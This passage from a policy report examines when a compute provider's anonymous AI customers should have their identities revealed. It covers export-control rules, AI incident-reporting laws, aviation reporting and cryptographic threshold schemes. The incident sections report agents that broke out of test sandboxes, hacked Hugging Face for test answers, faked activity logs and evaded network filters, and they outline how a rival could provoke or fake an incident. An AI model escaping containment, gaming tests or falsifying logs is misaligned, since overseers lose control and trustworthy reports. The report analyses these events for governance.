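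Until then, most matches would need a person to compare addresses, directors and founding dates. This requires limited judgement, because the reviewer decides only whether two records describe the same company, not whether the company is dangerous. The reviewer could work for the identity holder and ask the customer for its registration documents, so a false match would be dismissed without the regulator learning of it. Customers would also need a way to appeal wrong matches, which a later section discusses.

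### The American rule on remote access

The US remote-access rule is based on both who owns a customer and how much compute the customer can use. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly targets Chinese companies that use restricted American chips in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one such case, first reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in other Southeast Asian data centers.

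BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the sender has "knowledge" that they are for a data center that will provide significant computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a "D:5" country, meaning one under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data center that already has its chips starts serving such a company on a large scale, its owner or operator also needs a licence. Data centers that were doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

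"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Multiplying by the number of bits avoids the number-format error described earlier, because the smaller number of bits offsets a chip's extra speed with 8-bit numbers. A provider can calculate the total from the manufacturer's datasheet and the number of chips, without estimating how heavily the customer used them. The total for INF Tech's chips would have been seven or eight times the threshold.

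The disadvantage is that TPP measures capacity, not use. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for two years does not, even though it can do about 300 times as much computing. The threshold is also low compared with the earlier FLOP thresholds. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A trigger copied from this rule would reveal the identities of many companies that are nowhere near training a frontier model.

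An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as if they were one facility. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest. It also advises the industry to comment on how compute is added up. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether the rule adds different customers together. If it does, ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the threshold. An unmasking rule would have to count each customer separately, or all ten would lose their anonymity because they happened to rent from the same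 provider.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS's reason is that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is sensible in principle, but claims to it are hard to check. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos to users of its apps and also trains language models. It could truthfully claim the exemption for some of its chips, but the provider would have to trust ByteDance about which ones.

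BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. This is broader than the licence test, which depends only on headquarters. It also puts pressure on companies that would prefer not to ask who owns their customers, because "knowledge" under US export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company can't escape it by deliberately ignoring the facts.

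The rule can have a similar effect to an unmasking rule, because a licence application gives BIS a reason to ask who the customer is. An earlier BIS chip-licensing rule explicitly requires applicants to list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS considers applications under the new rule case by case, so officials still decide what happens to the customer. An unmasking scheme could release the name automatically after a match and similarly let an official decide whether to act on it.

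But a provider can also avoid applying for a licence by dropping the customer, and some seem to be doing so. In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis relays reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. A customer dropped by its provider stays anonymous, at least until it finds another provider. A regulator that wanted the names of such customers would have to make the trigger apply to any customer that had access above the threshold on any day, even if the account was later closed.

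The rule also leaves a large gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center there and use it from abroad. A scheme based on who the customer is, wherever the chips are, would close this gap.

### Who counts as the owner?

A company on the Entity List can have subsidiaries that aren't on it. For years, BIS's guidance treated even a majority-owned subsidiary as free of its owner's restrictions, as Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025) explains. On 29 September 2025, BIS reversed this with the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule. Any foreign company at least half owned by companies on the Entity List became subject to the same restrictions, even if BIS hadn't named it. The rule also covered foreign companies at least half owned by companies on BIS's list of military end users or by some SDNs.

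The rule adds together the stakes of all owners on the list. If one listed company holds 30 percent of a customer and another holds 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the restrictions apply. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a customer. The restrictions apply to the holding company, so its whole 50 percent stake counts and they apply to the customer too. This is true even though the listed company's indirect stake in the customer, found by multiplying the two percentages, is only 30 percent.

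The table shows how the tests treat five invented customers. "The designer" is a Chinese chip designer on the Entity List.

| Customer | Name on the Entity List? | Caught by the 50% rule? | Caught by a headquarters rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer itself | Yes | Already on the list | Yes |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| A German joint venture, half owned by the designer | No | Yes | Depends on who counts as the ultimate parent |
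| A German company, 30 percent owned by the designer | No | No | No |
| A Chinese hospital group with no link to the designer | No | No | Yes |

The headquarters rule is the most over-inclusive of the three, because it would reveal the hospital group just for being Chinese. Unlike the other two rules, it can also be avoided by moving headquarters. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, as a company may do for many legitimate reasons. If its owners also live outside China, the rule might no longer apply, even though the same people are doing the same work.

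The German company in the fourth row shows the limit of any fixed percentage. If a trigger revealed the customer's name at 50 percent ownership, an owner could avoid it by selling a few shares and keep much the same influence. BIS treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for more investigation, according to Kharon, a company that sells ownership data. A compliance officer can follow up on a warning sign by asking questions, but it is too vague for an automatic trigger.

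All these tests assume the identity holder knows who owns the customer. A shell company, which has little business of its own, may stand between the customer and the people who control it, or a nominee may hold shares in their own name for somebody else. Both arrangements can be legal, and both can hide an owner from anyone who checks only the registration papers. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* warns that checking names was no longer enough under the Affiliates Rule, and reports that BIS considered the government's free screening tool inadequate. The identity holder would have to buy commercial ownership data or ask customers to declare their owners, with penalties for lying, and either way the trigger would be most likely to catch companies that report their owners honestly.

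Some providers use location as a simpler test. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that Bitdeer, a cloud company, has blocked internet addresses in D:5 countries and strengthened its identity checks for all customers. An internet address shows roughly where a connection comes from but reveals little about who owns the company using it. The block would stop a French engineer visiting Shanghai, but not a Chinese company's office in Singapore or anyone in China who connected through a server elsewhere. Bitdeer can lift a mistaken block, but nobody can take back a released name, so an address should at most prompt the identity holder to recheck the customer's ownership.

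### The rule that lasted six weeks

The Affiliates Rule took effect on the day BIS issued it. BIS suspended it six weeks later as part of a deal with China, not because of how well it worked. President Trump and President Xi had met in South Korea, and Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that the US would suspend the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

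According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the restrictions would return automatically on 10 November 2026. BIS expected 245 fewer licence applications during the year without them. The day before they were due to return, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed them again, until 10 January 2027.

Suppose an unmasking scheme had already existed, with a trigger for any customer subject to Entity List restrictions. On 29 September 2025, subsidiaries that had been anonymous the day before would have become subject to unmasking. The regulator would have learned the name of a subsidiary that started a large training run in October, and kept it after the suspension, while one that waited until December would have stayed anonymous. The difference would have been due to a trade negotiation, not to anything either company did.

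The government's control of the list weakens the main argument for an automatic trigger, which is that customers can trust it to limit what officials do. Even if the identity holder has no discretion, the government can change whom the trigger reaches overnight by changing the list. Freezing the list as it stood when the scheme began would prevent this, but the list would soon miss the companies a regulator most wanted to find.

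A delay would work better if it applied only to changes in the general ownership rule. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after 42 days, so with a 60-day delay no subsidiary would have lost its anonymity under that rule. The trigger could still apply at once when BIS adds a company to the list by name. In that case BIS has made a public decision about the company, and a two-month wait might give the company time to finish a training run.

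## Should an incident reveal the customer?

The compute, capability and list triggers reveal a customer's name because of what the customer might do. An incident trigger applies only after something has gone wrong, such as a model helping somebody make a weapon, breaking into another company's computers or escaping its developer's control. After a disaster, hardly anyone would argue that the developer should stay anonymous. The hard parts are deciding which events count and working out whose model was involved.

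### What the law counts as an incident

California and New York both require developers to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, which they define as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the two laws cover the same events:

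- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The risk must be that the model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded control.
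- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The EU AI Act has a broader list of harms but no equivalent of the deception clause. The table compares the three laws, using the EU duties that apply to developers whose models pose systemic risk.

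| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The events listed above | The same events | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Who must report | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
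| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, developers that signed the Code of Practice have 2 days to report disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes a separate EU reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. That duty concerns finished products more than training runs, and the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the EU has postponed the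 obligations for many such systems until December 2027.

These laws assume that the regulator knows who the developer is. New York requires the largest developers to register their names, addresses and main owners in advance. A drafter who copied the American definition into a pseudonymous scheme would also copy its minimum size of 10²⁶ operations. If the scheme already gave the regulator customers' names at that threshold, the incident trigger would add almost nothing, because the regulator would already know every customer the trigger covered. The trigger is useful mainly for customers below the compute threshold, so the drafter would have to remove the minimum size from the definition.

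### Which parts could a clerk apply?

A clerk can confirm a death from a death certificate. A clerk can also check damage against the $1 billion limit, but someone has to estimate the damage first. New York makes that easier by excluding any fall in the value of a company's shares, which could otherwise exceed the limit on its own. The clerk would still have to decide whether the model "materially" contributed to the harm, which could take many months of investigation.

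Some vague terms can be defined precisely. In American aviation rules, "serious injury" includes any injury that puts a person in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within a week of the accident, and any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose. The definition is somewhat arbitrary, but a clerk can apply it. An unmasking rule could use the same definition and set a minimum sum of money for "serious harm to property".

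This is much harder to do for "deceptive techniques" or "materially increased catastrophic risk". In an internal test that came to light in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of a sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to get the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered whether OpenAI had to report this under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which has adopted the same definition. The harm was far too small for any of the clauses that require harm. It was unclear whether the deception clause applied, because the agents might have been deceiving OpenAI or might just have used every available means of solving the task. Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to establish,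 and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Others were more certain, though they disagreed. The newsletter Transformer called the hack a "textbook case" of loss of control. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is considerably better evidence of deception. An attester who rejected the case on 10 August might have accepted it three weeks later, so the customer's anonymity would have depended on who had investigated by then.

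The definition of an incident may change. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a stronger version of a law it had once opposed. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or failed safeguards. They favour this broad duty because reporting places little burden on a developer, and would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. Losing anonymity is burdensome, so by their reasoning an event could justify a report without justifying naming the customer.

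### The OpenAI pause of September 2026

A second OpenAI incident shows how the definitions apply when a model escapes its restrictions during training and does no obvious damage. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run was practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet. It found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report, in which OpenAI acknowledged that it had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of those models with tools.

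Suppose a developer known only by a pseudonym, unlike OpenAI, had the same incident and recognised it the day it happened. The table shows what each definition would have required, along with an invented alternative.

| Definition | Would the event count? | Latest date for a report, if it did |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 5 October |
| New York RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not | 23 September |
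| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably not | 25 September, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Invented rule: a model in training reaches a network that the customer had declared off limits | Yes | The same day |

Under the two American laws, only the deception clause could apply. The agent got past a control, but the public account doesn't show that it deceived anyone, and California had already decided that the more damaging July hack didn't qualify. Under European law, there was no known serious harm, and it is doubtful whether the duty covers a research model that the developer hasn't put on the market.

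The deadlines would have mattered too. OpenAI's pause was public by 26 September and ended on 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A report filed on the last day California allows would have reached the state four days after training resumed. New York's deadline would have given a regulator about a week to ask questions while training was paused.

The invented rule would have caught the event at once, and software could check it by comparing outgoing connections with a list of permitted addresses. It would also have caught much less important events. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test at Irregular, a security company that had connected its test environment to the internet by mistake. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. If the invented rule also covered testing, a faulty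 network setting would be enough to reveal a customer, even if the model had only downloaded a software update.

A pause in training would be a poor trigger, even though a provider can easily see thousands of chips go idle. Chips also go idle when hardware fails or a customer runs out of money. Worse, the trigger would give a customer that wanted to stay anonymous a reason to keep training after a dangerous incident.

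### Tracing an incident to a customer

The regulator already has the pseudonym when the customer reports its own incident. If someone else discovers the harm, an investigator has to identify the model that caused it, then find the training run that produced the model, and then find the pseudonym under which the provider recorded the run.

Identifying the model can take a long time. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the July attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming a developer, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. An attester might have had nothing to certify without OpenAI's cooperation.

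In another case, the delay was more than three months. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, AI agents began posting links on DSEWiki, a dormant German website for software developers, on 24 May 2026. A human moderator cleaned up the site in early June, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible. Researchers published their findings only in September. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages from agents that used 3,700 names and identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers also found visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI and traffic from the service ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI then acknowledged the incident.

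Most of this evidence would be weak without the acknowledgement. Anybody can pose as OpenAI's agent in a message. Anybody can also ask ChatGPT to open a web page, so a visit from its fetching service shows only that somebody was using ChatGPT. The internet addresses are better evidence, but a developer may dispute even a well-supported finding. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, according to the research group Transluce, agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time of the report.

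Even if investigators identify the right model, they may not be able to trace it to one training run. A developer may have trained the original model in one run and adapted it in three others, on chips from different providers. If the developer published the weights, thousands of other people could have modified them. A hash, the short code that identifies an exact file, helps only if the investigator has an unaltered copy of the weights, and most victims of an attack see only the model's actions.

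The last step depends on the provider's records, so it fails if the customer trained on its own chips, used a provider outside the scheme or rented through a reseller that registered the compute as its own. Errors also accumulate over the three steps. If an investigator has a 90 percent chance of getting each step right, and the errors are independent, the chance of naming the right customer is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent.

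When the harm comes directly from rented chips, tracing the customer is simpler because nobody has to identify the model. The victim's logs contain an internet address and a time, and the provider can look up which pseudonym was using that address. This would work best for a model that escaped during training, provided the logs were accurate and the provider had kept its own. But the address leads to whoever rented the machine, who may not have developed the model. In the Irregular case, it might have led to the testing company.

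### How to frame a competitor

A company could file a false report to draw the regulator's attention to a competitor. California and New York both let the public report incidents, and the state offices may review those reports but don't have to. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. Under an unmasking rule, a report from the public should trigger only an investigation.

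Faking the incident takes more effort but may be more convincing. The competitor could run its own agents, have them attack a website under the rival's name, and copy phrases the rival's model tends to use. It could also provoke a real incident by opening an ordinary account with the rival and tricking the model into attacking something. The logs would then be genuine and lead to the right model. A more elaborate method would exploit the kind of mistake made at Irregular. If the competitor learned the name of a fictional target in the rival's test, it could register a real website under that name and hope the test environment was connected to the internet.

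An attester can defend against faked incidents by requiring evidence that an outsider can't produce, such as the provider's own record of the connection. A provoked incident is harder to rule out because every technical record is true. The attester would have to find out who gave the model its instructions, which the developer usually knows and the provider doesn't.

### Is the customer to blame?

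Theft of a model's weights is an awkward reason to reveal the customer, because the customer is the victim. The thief may have no pseudonym to unmask. A regulator needs to know which model was stolen and what it can do, but it can ask the customer through the provider without learning the customer's name. The customer could also choose to identify itself if it wanted the government's help. Forcing it to do so would add the risk of a leak to the harm it had already suffered, and a leak might attract other thieves by revealing that its security was poor. The American laws cover theft only when someone dies or is injured, and even then a dead person's family would have more reason to ask who the thief was than who the customer was.

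A loss of control during training gives the regulator a much better reason to want the customer's name. The customer chose the safeguards, can stop the run and may lose control again. But this is also the kind of incident that the regulator depends most on the customer to report. The public knows how the September agent got out because OpenAI explained it. A provider might have noticed an unusual connection, but without seeing the customer's code it couldn't have known that the connection broke the customer's own rules.

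When a user causes harm with a finished model, the developer may have done nothing wrong. The developer's name is often already public, since companies usually sell models under their own brand. Unmasking matters more if the developer supplies the model privately or has published it anonymously. New York's law lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm, but an automatic rule would release the name before the developer could make that argument. The trigger should therefore require evidence of a failure by the developer, and assessing that evidence again takes judgement.

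An attack on the compute provider could expose innocent customers. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the July incident also affected customer environments at other AI infrastructure services. If a break-in at a provider counted as an incident for every run on its machines, all its customers would lose their anonymity. The provider should report the attack in its own name, and a customer should be identified only if its model or staff carried out the attack.

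### Would customers stop reporting?

The main objection to an incident trigger is that customers will hide incidents to stay anonymous. Suppose the customer in the earlier example, which values its anonymity at $10 million, faces a $1 million penalty for failing to report, New York's maximum for a first violation. Reporting costs the customer $10 million. If it stays silent and the regulator finds out, it loses $11 million. Silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 91 percent. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent, the penalty would have to rise to $90 million to make reporting worthwhile.

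OpenAI's disclosures suggest that this calculation is incomplete. The company published an account of the September incident although the law probably didn't require it to. But its earlier disclosure came after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and OpenAI has a public reputation, so a pseudonymous customer would have less to gain from disclosing an incident. Arnold and Llerena also point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, and suggest letting developers submit anonymous, aggregated reports.

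American aviation has long dealt with the same problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which had no power to punish them. It became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

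1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns an accident or a crime. If so, it passes the report to the authorities with the name attached.
3. Otherwise, an analyst may call the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the strip, keeps no copy of the name and removes other identifying details from the report.
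4. NASA adds reports to a public database and sends out warnings about urgent hazards.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish the people who send them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days, as long as the mistake was unintentional and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The pilot can use the returned, date-stamped strip to prove that the report was made in time.

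The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who reported in confidence. Its warnings have led to changes in charts, procedures and equipment. Nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. Nor can the reports be used to measure how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them and the waiver encourages them to report mistakes that might get them into trouble. There is good evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting, but mostly just examples to suggest that reporting saves lives.

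*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, treats whether reporters are anonymous and whether reports go to a regulator as separate design questions. NASA's system suggests that both matter. A compute scheme could also send incident reports to a body that can't fine anyone, but it couldn't protect reporters quite as well. NASA gives the reporter's name back, while the identity holder has to keep it. An AI developer would also be easier to recognise from the details of its report than one pilot among hundreds of thousands.

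The exception for accidents probably deters few pilots from reporting, because investigators will learn about a crash anyway. An incident trigger could follow the same principle and release names only after deaths, serious injuries or large losses that somebody outside the company can see. Customers could then report escapes and near misses under their pseudonyms, as with the September incident, without triggering the release of their names. Arnold and Llerena criticise the current laws for requiring reports mainly of disasters that the government would already know about. That is a serious fault in a rule meant to produce information, but it matters much less in a rule for releasing names, because the regulator would already know about the disaster and lack only the customer's identity.

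Aviation investigators, however, can usually tell whose aircraft crashed. A customer whose model has killed someone might be the only party that knows the model was involved, and under this trigger it would lose its anonymity by reporting it. The scheme would need a far larger penalty for concealing a death than for failing to report a near miss, and provider records good enough to make concealment risky.

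## Can anonymity be built so that the event itself reveals the customer?

All the triggers considered so far rely on an identity holder to keep the customer's name secret until the event occurs and then hand it over. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to avoid this reliance in some cases. They hide a user's identity inside digital tokens so that if the user breaks a rule, whoever collects the tokens has enough information to calculate the identity. No one has to decide to unmask the user, and the tokens alone don't reveal who they are before they break the rule.

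### Spending the same coin twice

The idea comes from digital money. A digital coin is a string of numbers that a bank has signed, so its owner can copy it and spend the copies in different shops. The bank can prevent this if every shop contacts it before accepting a coin, but that was expensive in the 1980s. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) proposed the first untraceable coins that a shop could accept without contacting the bank and that would still expose anyone who spent one twice.

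In *Detecting Double Spending*, the programmer Hal Finney explains that the customer, Alice, shows identification to the bank when she opens her account, so she isn't anonymous at the start. The scheme then has five steps.

1. Alice prepares a batch of sealed candidates for the coin. In each one, she splits her account number into two parts that look like random numbers on their own.
2. The bank picks half of the candidates at random and asks Alice to open them. If they contain her account number, the bank signs the rest without seeing inside them and charges her a dollar.
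3. When Alice pays, the shop sends her a random string of zeros and ones, one digit for each remaining candidate. The digit determines which of the two parts she reveals.
4. The shop later sends her answers to the bank, which pays the shop and keeps the answers.
5. If Alice spends the coin again, the second shop sends a different string. Wherever the two strings differ, the bank now has both parts and can work out her account number.

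With 20 candidates in the coin, two random strings would match about once in a million times. If Alice spends the coin once, the bank cannot trace it to her, even with unlimited computing power.

Chaum and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in this basic version. First, Alice could conspire with the second shop, which would send the bank a copy of the first shop's record. The bank would know that one shop was lying, but it couldn't tell which one or identify Alice. They fixed this by giving every shop its own fixed string. Second, the bank could frame Alice by inventing evidence, because it knows her account number. They prevented this by having her add random numbers and a digital signature, so that the bank could prove its case only with numbers it would learn if she spent the coin twice. A compute customer would need the same protection against a registry that knew its name.

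### A secret on a line

The principle needs only the equation of a straight line. Suppose a customer's identity is the number 42. The customer picks a slope at random, say 17, and does all the arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97:

y = 42 + 17x (mod 97)

The customer's first use of the token reveals the point (1, 59). Anyone who sees this point knows that the secret and the slope add up to 59, after dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. But the secret could be 42 with a slope of 17, 10 with a slope of 49, or 90 with a slope of 66, since 90 + 66 = 156, which leaves a remainder of 59. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so the point rules out none of them.

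If the customer uses the token again, they reveal the point (2, 76). The slope is then 76 − 59 = 17, and the secret is 59 − 17 = 42. A real system would replace 97 with a prime number dozens of digits long, so that nobody could find the identity by trying every possibility.

A curve can hide the secret for longer. Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret into pieces so that any *k* of them rebuild it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing at all. For a budget of ten uses, the customer takes a polynomial of degree ten:

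y = s + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c₁₀x¹⁰ (mod p)

Here *s* is the identity, *p* is the large prime, and the customer chooses the ten coefficients *c* at random. The equation has eleven unknowns, so every value of *s* remains possible until an eleventh point determines it.

### Eleven compute tokens

In a compute scheme, each point could serve as a token that the provider demands for every 10²⁴ FLOP and passes to the regulator under the customer's pseudonym. After ten tokens, the regulator would know that the customer had paid for 10²⁵ FLOP, but the tokens would reveal nothing about the customer's name. To continue, the customer would have to hand over an eleventh token, which would let the regulator calculate the name. With 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, as in the earlier example, each token would last almost three days and the eleventh would be due on day 29.

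Before issuing the tokens, a registry would have to check that the polynomial contained the customer's real identity. It could open half of a batch of sealed candidates, as the bank does, or ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It would also have to limit each ultimate owner to one set of tokens, just as each owner needs a single pseudonym.

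The main attraction of this design is that the threshold is part of the mathematics. A regulator with only eight points on a polynomial of degree ten couldn't lower the threshold to get a name. It could set a lower threshold for future tokens, but tokens already issued would keep theirs.

However, like any trigger, the tokens give no protection if the regulator can demand the name from the provider. The ability to work offline, which made digital coins attractive to shops, also matters little here, since a provider can easily contact a registry once every three days. A law that forbade providers to go beyond 10²⁵ FLOP until the customer had given the regulator its name would have much the same effect, so tokens are worth the extra trouble mainly if customers distrust the registry or expect the regulator to move the threshold.

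### Limits that refill

Later researchers replaced the single coin with an allowance. Governments require reports of large cash payments, so some researchers designed digital cash that could identify anyone who spent more than a set amount with one merchant. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) limits how often someone can use a service. In one of its examples, sensors in cars report road conditions anonymously, and a hijacked sensor might flood the system with false reports. Each sensor gets *n* tokens per period, refilled automatically. A sensor that sends more than *n* reports in a period has to reuse a token, which gives the system two equations from which to calculate the sensor's identity.

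If a compute scheme refilled a customer's ten tokens every January, the customer could use ten in December and ten more in January, and train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without revealing its name. The 12-month rolling count described earlier would detect this run.

In *Efficient Schemes for Anonymous Yet Authorized and Bounded Use of Cloud Resources*, Slamanig applied similar methods to renting processor time. Slamanig considers ordinary digital coins impractical for this because small enough units would require a huge number of them. Instead, each customer holds one token that records the customer's total use, and the provider updates the token after each job without learning the total. If a customer tries to exceed its limit, the provider refuses the job and the customer stays anonymous.

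*ZK API Usage Credits*, a February 2026 proposal by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also uses a line. It would let customers pay anonymously for AI queries or cloud computing. Each customer pays a deposit and numbers its requests. If a customer uses one number for two different requests, the provider gets two points on the line and can calculate the customer's secret key. Anyone who has the key can claim the deposit. The key doesn't contain a legal name, so a compute scheme would have to link each key to one.

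A former engineer at Hugging Face replied that a provider could often use the length and timing of anonymous requests to tell which came from the same customer. Large training runs would be even easier to recognise. Anonymity methods still attract commercial interest. In *Anonymous credentials* (2025), the internet company Cloudflare discussed using them to limit bots and AI agents.

### Apple's thirty photographs

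In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people upload to iCloud. The customer's phone would turn each photo into a short code, compare it with an encrypted list using a form of private set intersection, and attach the result to the photo in an encrypted "voucher". According to Apple (2021), its servers would be unable to open the vouchers or count the matches until an account passed a threshold, initially set at 30. They could then open only the matching vouchers, each of which would contain something like a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple would know whose account it was from the start, so the threshold would protect the account's contents but not the owner's identity.

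Apple tested the codes on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, an account with a million photos would have one false match on average, and would be extremely unlikely to reach the threshold of 30 by chance. This reasoning works best if the errors are independent, because 30 nearly identical photos of one scene might all match through a single coincidence.

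Even with that claimed error rate, Apple planned two more checks after an account crossed the threshold. A second, independent code would check the matches, and a human reviewer would then look at the pictures before Apple closed the account and reported its owner. Apple's document states that "there is no automated reporting" in the system. With compute tokens, a reviewer could check the provider's logs, but by then the regulator could already have calculated the customer's name.

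*Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, a 2026 study of the affair by Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, found that hardly anyone disputed the mathematical proofs. Critics feared that a government could make Apple search for political images, or that a dishonest employee could add other pictures to the list. Apple had tried to limit such abuse by using only codes supplied by child-safety organisations under at least two governments, and by sending the same list to every phone. Critics also had evidence that people could fool the image codes.

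Canetti and colleagues also found a leak that years of public criticism had missed. To save space, Apple's storage system encrypted identical photos in the same way, which could reveal which accounts held known images, even accounts below the 30-image threshold. The threshold method could work perfectly and still fail to protect people, because the storage system revealed the same information. A compute customer faces a similar risk if the size and date of its run match a story in the trade press.

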